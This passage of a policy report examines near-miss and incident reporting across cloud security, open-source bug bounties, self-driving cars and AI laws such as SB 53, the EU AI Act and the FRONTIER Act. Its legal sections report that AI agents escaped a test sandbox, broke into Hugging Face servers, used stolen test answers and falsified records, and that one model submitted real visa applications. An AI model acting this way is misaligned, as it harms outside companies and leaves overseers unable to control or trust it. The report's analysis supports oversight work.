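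Most agencies invited reports of flaws in their own systems only after an order required it. The order did not require them to look for flaws themselves and announce them, but deployers would be doing something closer to that under a near-miss scheme.

According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The law itself did not change. British researchers still lack a comparable defence, and in July 2026 the government again told Parliament that such a defence belonged in a different bill, which had not yet appeared.

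These promises work because the organisation that receives the report is often the one the researcher fears, so an agency can reassure a tester by giving up its power to complain. The freight company, however, doesn't need permission to examine its own bookkeeping agent, and whoever receives its report cannot waive a customer's right to sue or take its business elsewhere.

### Flaws that customers would never notice

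When a company fixes a flaw in a program that people install, it has to tell them to update. A cloud service runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once without telling anyone. Security researchers call this silent patching. It spares customers some worry, but customers cannot check whether anyone used the flaw against them before the fix, and other providers with a similar design don't learn that they should look for the flaw in their own services.

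According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud providers commonly did not disclose vulnerabilities when customers had nothing to install. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even in those cases. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November, as SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reported.

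Microsoft's stated reasons were that openness would help it and its partners learn, and that a maturing industry should value transparency. It also cited a change in the CVE programme's rules. Organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers, including Microsoft, now "should" publish a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm *or* if somebody else needs to act on it or assess the risk. Microsoft drew attention to the "or", which means that a dangerous flaw should be published even if the provider has already dealt with it. The rule is a recommendation, so organisations are expected to follow it but face no penalty if they don't.

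When a cloud provider finds and fixes a flaw on its own, outsiders are unlikely to discover it, as with an agent near miss. The chance of discovery (q in the rule from the first section) is higher if an outside researcher found the flaw and could publish it even if the provider does not.

Google was still publishing such flaws in 2026. On 13 July, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described a flaw in repositories (stores of files and code) in its data analysis service BigQuery and two other products. A logged-in attacker might have been able to take over another customer's repository. Google rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything. Google disclosed this serious weakness more than a year and a half after making its promise, whereas factories that report themselves to the EPA mostly admit to missing paperwork.

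It is much harder to say how complete the disclosures are. Both companies mark these CVEs with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", so anyone can count them. But Microsoft gave no figure for the flaws it had previously fixed without disclosing them, and outsiders cannot see how many it still leaves out. A rising count would be as ambiguous here as in aviation. Microsoft's promise also covers only critical flaws, and Microsoft itself rates how severe its flaws are.

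Companies probably publish CVEs without the threat of a fine partly because CVEs are not very embarrassing. Every large vendor has many, and Microsoft lets customers filter out the ones that need no action. The expected loss from reporting (R) is therefore small, while security staff at large customers may appreciate the candour. An AI deployer that published its near misses today would stand out, because hardly anyone else does. If that is right, the first few companies to report would face a larger R than those that followed, and a scheme that got many deployers to start together might work better than one that recruited them one at a time.

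Companies can still make it look as if they have fewer flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, Cisco began in July 2026 to group related flaws under single "umbrella" CVEs and to give low-risk flaws less priority for individual advisories. This saves readers time, but it also makes the total look smaller than the number of flaws found and makes it harder to tell which researcher deserves credit for each flaw. A deployer could likewise combine 40 blocked payments into one near-miss report, which would be sensible if they had one cause and the report said how many payments were blocked.

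The CVE programme has a partial remedy for vendors that play down their flaws. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and somebody else will assign it. Stenberg gives this as one reason curl cannot dismiss minor flaws. Appeals would also be useful in a near-miss scheme, for example if a developer and a deployer disagreed about what happened. But people outside the company can appeal only if they know about the event. This is easier with curl, because anyone can read its code.

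### More reports than anyone can check

Before curl closed its bounty, it was struggling with reports of flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, the team started asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders did little because they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public reduced the problem but did not end it.

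Since spring 2026, accurate reports have almost entirely replaced invented ones. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026). Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for a single release, a record for the project, and *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) described the strain on the team as unlike anything before. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's post about attempts to rewrite curl in another programming language.

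Better reports can increase a recipient's work. If each report takes t hours to check and a share v of them are valid, each valid one costs t/v hours of checking. Suppose t is three hours. With 100 reports and 5% valid, the team spends 300 hours, or 60 for every real flaw. With 200 reports and 15% valid, the cost per real flaw falls to 20 hours, but the team spends 600 hours on checking and then has 30 flaws to fix instead of five. (These figures are invented.)

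The curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for July. Only one arrived, by private email to Stenberg, who ignored it. The CVE programme had warned curl that its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no emergency occurred. No new company signed up for paid support, which Stenberg had promised to continue through the month. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known about the pause.

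The pause gave the maintainers a rest but did not solve the problem. The next release fixed nine vulnerabilities, and the one after that, on a shortened schedule, fixed 22. People may have held back reports of some of those vulnerabilities in July.

On 26 October the curl project began asking people to report less serious flaws in public. Only flaws likely to rate "high" or "critical" now go through a private channel, and more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level. Outsiders can help assess public reports and suggest repairs, but they can also exploit a flaw before the fix comes out. Stenberg accepts that risk only because these flaws are less dangerous.

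A few days later, curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important free software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived in a single email on 5 November. The team sorted them as follows.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

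About 91% of the findings were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the team had recently tightened. The disagreement was mostly about how important the problems were, since many of them depended on combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose.

A near-miss scheme would face the same difficulty if an agent kept trying to open a forbidden folder. The recipient also can't safely ignore a source of trivial reports, because the same source may also find serious flaws. Tong had used the same Anthropic scanner to find the serious flaw that curl fixed in October.

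Other projects are under similar pressure. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing software with its strongest models, had found 6,202 apparent high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects by July 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. Of those that people had checked, 90.6% were genuine. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious new CVEs in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house that validates findings, removes duplicates and helps prioritise repairs.

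AI could make near-miss reports just as easy to produce. The freight company could have a model read its logs every night and draft a report on each blocked payment, which would cut the cost of preparing each one (c) almost to nothing. Most of the work would then fall to the recipient. Checking the reports would also be harder than it is for curl's team, because many of curl's reports now include a demonstration that anybody can run, while an agent's mistake may never recur in the same way.

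### Reporting flaws in AI systems

People who find flaws in AI models have had less protection than those who find flaws in ordinary software. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

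Shayne Longpre and others proposed in 2025 that AI companies borrow from software security and accept reports of every kind of flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar measures: standard report forms, rules for testers, legal protection for those who follow the rules, and a centre that sends each report to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

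Legal protection has advanced a little since then. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for others, published standard terms that an AI company can adopt to authorise good-faith testing. Like the federal promise of 2020, these terms protect the tester, but not a company that admits to its own problems.

To see how far sharing had got, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The researchers attribute this partly to competition. Many AI researchers did not even know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The developers' channels also differ in what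 they accept:

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Allowed |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Allowed |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Allowed |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No |

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this confusion. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has happened, whether a malicious person could exploit the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The answers determine what the form asks next. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers,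 agencies and databases at once.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the tool, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports from it. This commitment does not oblige a developer to publish a report or act on it. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether the tool increases reporting to future research.

For a deployer, the most promising use of such channels may be to report to the company that made its model. As an outsider, the freight company could tell Anthropic privately about the $90,000 payment, at little risk to its reputation, and might get a more reliable model in return. But a wrong amount with no attacker involved probably doesn't count as a vulnerability, so Anthropic's channel might not accept the report. FLARE-AI would accept it and let the freight company stay anonymous. Other freight companies would still hear about the problem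 only if Anthropic or another recipient of the report decided to tell them.

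## Self-driving cars: published safety counts and false reports

For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report something close to a count of near misses. Journalists used the figures to rank the companies, the companies objected, and in April 2026 the state replaced the count with other measures. Most of these companies are developers as well as deployers, because they wrote their own driving software. But like the freight company, they run an AI system in everyday use and depend on customers who must decide whether to trust it.

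### What counted as a disengagement

In most test cars, a human safety driver sits behind the wheel while software drives. A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the software has failed or the driver must take over immediately for safety. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies had to report each year how far their test cars drove themselves, and when and why they disengaged.

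A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid hitting a cyclist has had a near miss, but one who takes over at roadworks the software was never meant to handle probably has not. Companies could count both takeovers because the state did not define "safe operation" or say how quickly a driver had to act for a takeover to be "immediate", as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out.

Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement affected the count. Between April 2017 and June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles, and Apple counted 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by software. It then began reporting only "important disengagements", those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation, and had 28 in the next 56,135 miles. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's rate went from one disengagement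 every 1.1 miles to one every 2,005.

Apple explained the change to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and its narrower definition was arguably a better measure of near misses. But Apple decided which disengagements were important, and nobody could compare its count with figures from companies that used other definitions.

### How a safety report became a ranking

Reporters ranked companies by the average distance their cars drove between disengagements. The figures below come from Axios' *By the numbers* (2019), Claims Journal (2020) and The Robot Report.

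| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement | Waymo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,154 | 5,205 | 114% |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 8% |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 5% |

Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise belonged to General Motors (GM). In February 2019, Waymo (2019) publicised its falling disengagement rate. A year later, after Cruise had almost caught up, Waymo said the measure did not distinguish its performance from that of other companies. Waymo may have changed its mind for good reasons, but a company with a large lead has less incentive to look for flaws in the measure.

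Cruise's co-founder, Kyle Vogt, called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most purposes. His criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest because Cruise's figure had just improved by 134%. The DMV agreed that nobody should use the reports to compare companies, because the companies tested in different places and conditions.

Companies could also improve their figures without making their cars safer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, said a company could drive many easy motorway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, worried that safety drivers would feel pressure not to intervene. This is the more serious problem, because a driver who delays intervening for the sake of the company's figures could cause a crash. If customers ranked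 freight companies by the number of payments their clerks blocked, the clerks might feel similar pressure to let doubtful payments through.

Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' complaints seemed disingenuous because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

Companies also stopped reporting disengagements and mileage to the DMV when they moved from testing to commercial deployment. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that they stopped because they had to report only crashes at that stage.

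### What California collects now

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included disengagement reports. The companies opposed expanding them, arguing that many disengagements were routine. The DMV accepted this argument and removed the reports from its revised draft that December, as Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported. The final rules followed on 28 April 2026 and gave companies 120 days to prepare for the new reports.

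California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes what companies must now report during testing, generally every month:

- A system failure is a malfunction or loss of performance that makes a test driver take over because the software can't drive reliably.
- An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away.
- A hard-braking event is a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The car must brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
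- Companies must also report the miles their cars drove in autonomous mode.

All of these reporting requirements except the one for hard braking also apply to companies with deployment permits, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Before the immobilisation reports, the DMV heard about stranded cars only from social media and the news.

The new rules may also miss some of the most useful near misses. If software that appears to be working normally misjudges a cyclist and the driver takes over, the company has to decide whether that was a "malfunction". Hard-braking reports do not depend on such a judgment, because a computer can apply the threshold, but they would omit a car that swerved to safety or one that failed to brake and narrowly missed somebody. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies explain what caused each hard-braking event, because companies would have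 had to review the data by hand.

A numerical threshold could work for some agents. A rule covering every payment over $10,000 that a person or bank stopped would include the freight company's $90,000 payment, and the company would not have to decide whether the error was "significant".

### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order since 2021. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. A crash can require a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash merely because the driver took over just before it.

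NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. In the most urgent cases, companies now have five days to report a crash instead of one, according to Mondaq. They no longer have to report some self-driving crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage (Automotive Service Association, 2025). Several companies no longer each have to report the same crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). These changes make the data easier to use, but they also remove some of the minor scrapes that were the closest thing in it to near misses.

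The dispute with Tesla is about whether its crash reporting, which the law already requires, is complete and on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes months late. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 120 suspect reports and asks when Tesla first learned of each crash. NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers described to Tesla but Tesla may never have reported.

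A technical fault, rather than an intent to hide crashes, could explain the delays. The deadline starts only when a company receives notice of a crash, so NHTSA needs Tesla's internal records to determine whether Tesla learned of a crash late or reported it late. OpenAI's incidents raised the same problem. NHTSA can demand Tesla's records and seek penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of failures to answer. No recipient of voluntary near-miss reports would have that power.

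Tesla also hides details in the reports NHTSA publishes, claiming they are confidential business information. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators say Tesla is the only company that does this regularly. They complain that Tesla meanwhile advertises its driving software as far safer than human drivers, using figures that count a crash only if the software was on in the five seconds before it.

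The letter draws on a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla workers described videos of Tesla cars nearly hitting children. The federal order does not require companies to report such near misses. The public heard about them because these workers talked to journalists.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet (Fortune, 2024).

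Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day. The staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, according to Cruise's summary of an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. Connection problems prevented some officials from seeing that part. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the staff did not mention the dragging aloud, though Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees already knew about it.

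The DMV said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. It learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again, and obtained the full footage on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A later report, due after 30 days, included it.

| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Danger to the public and the omission |
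| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | The omission |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to NHTSA |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, but Cruise lost far more when it could no longer run its driverless service in California. Vogt and another founder resigned, and Cruise laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in late 2024.

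Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators in the oral briefings. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation. Smith (2024) had already noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

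It is uncertain how much of the damage came from the omission rather than the crash. In August 2023, after Cruise's taxis had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated only a temporary 50% cut in the fleet. The October crash was much worse, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. Still, the three fines were for what Cruise told the authorities, and the omission made it harder for them to trust its promise to fix the software.

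Under the rule from the first section, Cruise's expected cost of concealment was very high, because police, paramedics and several agencies knew about the crash, and the agencies could compare what Cruise had told each of them. None of them would know about a payment that a clerk blocked. A cautious lawyer might even conclude from Cruise's case that a company should not report near misses voluntarily, because it cannot get into trouble for leaving something out of a report it never files.

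### Waymo's data and who has checked it

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crash rates online, with files that researchers can download. Its figures to March 2026 cover more than 220 million miles in five cities. They show 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers would have on comparable roads, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo has also published peer-reviewed studies, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

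The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the crash reports that all the companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant events, such as crashes where the automation was off. They judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where there was little data.

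IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count, and its result supports Waymo's general claim. But it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conflict between access and independence. Only the operator has the mileage data needed for a meaningful comparison, but it also has an interest in the result.

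IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Waymo's disclosure suggests that concern for reputation can lead a company to publish a good safety record. It is much weaker evidence that the same concern would lead a company to publish its near misses, which the crash rates Waymo advertises do not include.

### When silence looks bad

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), offered a theory of why companies might publish bad news as well as good. They argued that buyers will treat silence as a bad sign. The better companies then disclose their results to avoid looking average, which makes the companies that stay silent look worse.

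Suppose four companies run similar agents and had 10, 20, 30 and 40 near misses last year. Customers prefer fewer, and they know the four figures but not which company has which. Publishing is free, and nobody can publish a false figure.

1. If all four stay silent, customers assume that each had the average, 25. The companies with 10 and 20 gain by publishing.
2. Customers then assume that each silent company had 35. The company with 30 now gains by publishing too.
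3. Only the company with 40 is left, and its silence gives it away.

The argument requires customers to know that every company has a figure to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that when customers don't know this, companies with bad figures can stay silent. If there are also four companies that have never counted their near misses and can't prove it, and their true figures also average 25, then six companies are silent after those with 10 and 20 publish. Customers' best guess for each silent company is (4 × 25 + 30 + 40) / 6, or about 28. The companies with 30 and 40 would look worse if they published, so they stay silent.

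| Near misses | All companies have counted | Four in five have counted | Half have counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 20 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 30 | Publishes | Publishes | Silent |
| 40 | Silence reveals the figure | Silent | Silent |
| Customers' guess for a silent company | 40 | 32.5 | 28.3 |

Dye's explanation doesn't fit the other robotaxi companies' silence about mileage well, because everyone assumes these companies know how far their cars have driven. The companies may want to hide their plans from competitors, or they may have driven too little for a crash rate to mean much. Passengers may also ignore crash rates when choosing a taxi, in which case a company loses nothing by staying silent.

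Dye's explanation fits near misses involving AI agents much better. Many deployers don't search their logs, so a customer who hears nothing from the freight company can't tell whether it had no near misses, never looked, or found 40 and kept quiet. Silence does little harm to the company's reputation until customers know that it has looked. An auditor could confirm, without revealing the number, that the company had counted its blocked payments, and customers could then infer more from its silence.

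In this example, reputation also gives companies a reason to keep safety counts, since they can publish a good figure and hide a bad one. However, a regulator may use their records against them, as happened to Coors. The example also assumes that every company counts the same thing, which Apple and its rivals did not. Finally, it assumes that a low count means a safer company, which Edmondson's hospital study gives reason to doubt.

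## Legal duties to report AI incidents and their treatment of near misses

A company that is legally required to report an event needs no other incentive to do so. Credit, reputation and safe harbours matter for events that the law doesn't cover, which for AI agents include nearly all near misses. Most reporting laws bind developers, and most require a report only after someone has been hurt.

### Who must report what

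California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which means one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The company must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lists four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
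- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

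New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which apply from the start of 2027, define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Only the fourth kind of incident in that definition can happen without harming anyone.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. The first has applied since August 2025 to makers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The second covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU postponed it to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under both duties, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting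 fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two 2026 bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would go further than any of these laws.

| Law or bill | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Near misses | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Only dangerous deception | No |
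| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours in New York | In New York, $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Only dangerous deception | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | No |
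| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027 and 2028) | Providers and deployers | Serious incident | Providers, 15 days or less; deployers, immediately | Set by each member state | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, more broadly defined | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Some | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers chosen by the Commerce Department | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, and near misses | 7 days | $2 million per violation per day | Yes | Only those that substantially modify a model |

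California requires only four things in a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also exempts these reports from public-records law, though officials may pass them to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government. The public gets only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. EU officials must likewise protect trade secrets, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from disclosure. A company would probably lose fewer customers by reporting an incident confidentially to an official than by disclosing it publicly.

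WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that California's fines apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must also publish a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* notes that they can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. A developer that promised in its framework to report near misses would presumably be bound by that promise, so its lawyers have a reason to leave it out.

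California's SB 53 deliberately targets developers, not the businesses that use their models (MultiState, 2025). The freight company could still send a report, because the state's reporting channel also accepts reports from the public. But officials must review reports from developers, while they only "may" review those from the public.

Older laws do apply to deployers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones in the United States. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, and some healthcare and financial companies have further duties. If the freight company's agent emailed customers' bank details to a stranger, one of these laws might well apply, but probably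 none would if the clerk stopped the email.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each of its conditions in July. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but nobody outside the company then knew whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion with limited financial damage was far from the mass harm the law describes.

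State officials reached the same conclusion with less explanation. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion's wording is narrower and covers only tests designed to elicit the deception in question.

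Later that month, METR found that some agents had falsified their records, which strengthened the argument that they had been deceptive. But a court might not regard fooling an automated scorer as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. Either way, reasonable lawyers could disagree about the question of catastrophic risk, which is awkward because the law leaves the first decision to the company.

Similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reporting threshold is so high, it is hard to tell a developer that ignores the law from one that has had nothing to report.

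OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company may have learned from the summer's events, but it also has a commercial reason to want a stronger law. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report would subject OpenAI's competitors to the same scrutiny.

### Whether EU law required a report

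OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, as GovAI points out. Whether it had to is disputed, and the dispute is partly about when a model comes under the Act. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet cover what they did. But the exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the agents broke into real servers at Hugging Face, although OpenAI never intended to test anything there. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the exclusion would be a weak defence for its part in the attack.

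Even if the Act applied, it would require a report only if the break-in counted as a serious incident. The break-in killed nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, so it would have to qualify as serious harm to property or a breach of rights such as data protection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the code is voluntary, so it can't determine what the Act requires.

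The European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models under the Act until 2 August 2026, when the break-in was already public. OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities is therefore poor evidence of what the threat of a fine achieves. GovAI also criticizes the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation or making developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

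Few other countries seem to have gone further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing". The assessment treats the two as one indicator, so some of those countries may collect reports of harm but do little about near misses.

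### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The bill's list of critical safety incidents resembles California's, but it includes theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, concludes that any model that breaks out of its test environment would trigger a federal report within 72 hours. That is plausible, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the commentary urges the sponsors to add a definition.

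On this reading, the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted to the real State Department website. But an agent that tried to break out and failed would still be under control, so its developer would not have to report the attempt unless it involved dangerous deception.

The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the bill for giving this official no power to demand documents and for specifying little about what a report must contain. The bill would also let any employee report an incident directly, but it drops the whistleblower protection in an earlier draft, so an employee could be fired for reporting.

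According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, though states could still regulate deployers. It names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse.

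The AI Incident Reporting Act is less well known but says much more about near misses. Representative Moran introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, before the summer's break-ins became public. It would require a report when a model shows that it is *attempting* to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, so a failed attempt would count. It also has a clause on near misses in general. A developer would have to report an event if all of these were true:

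- A listed kind of incident or harm was reasonably likely to occur.
- It would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.
- Only circumstances unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as what a third party did or sheer luck.

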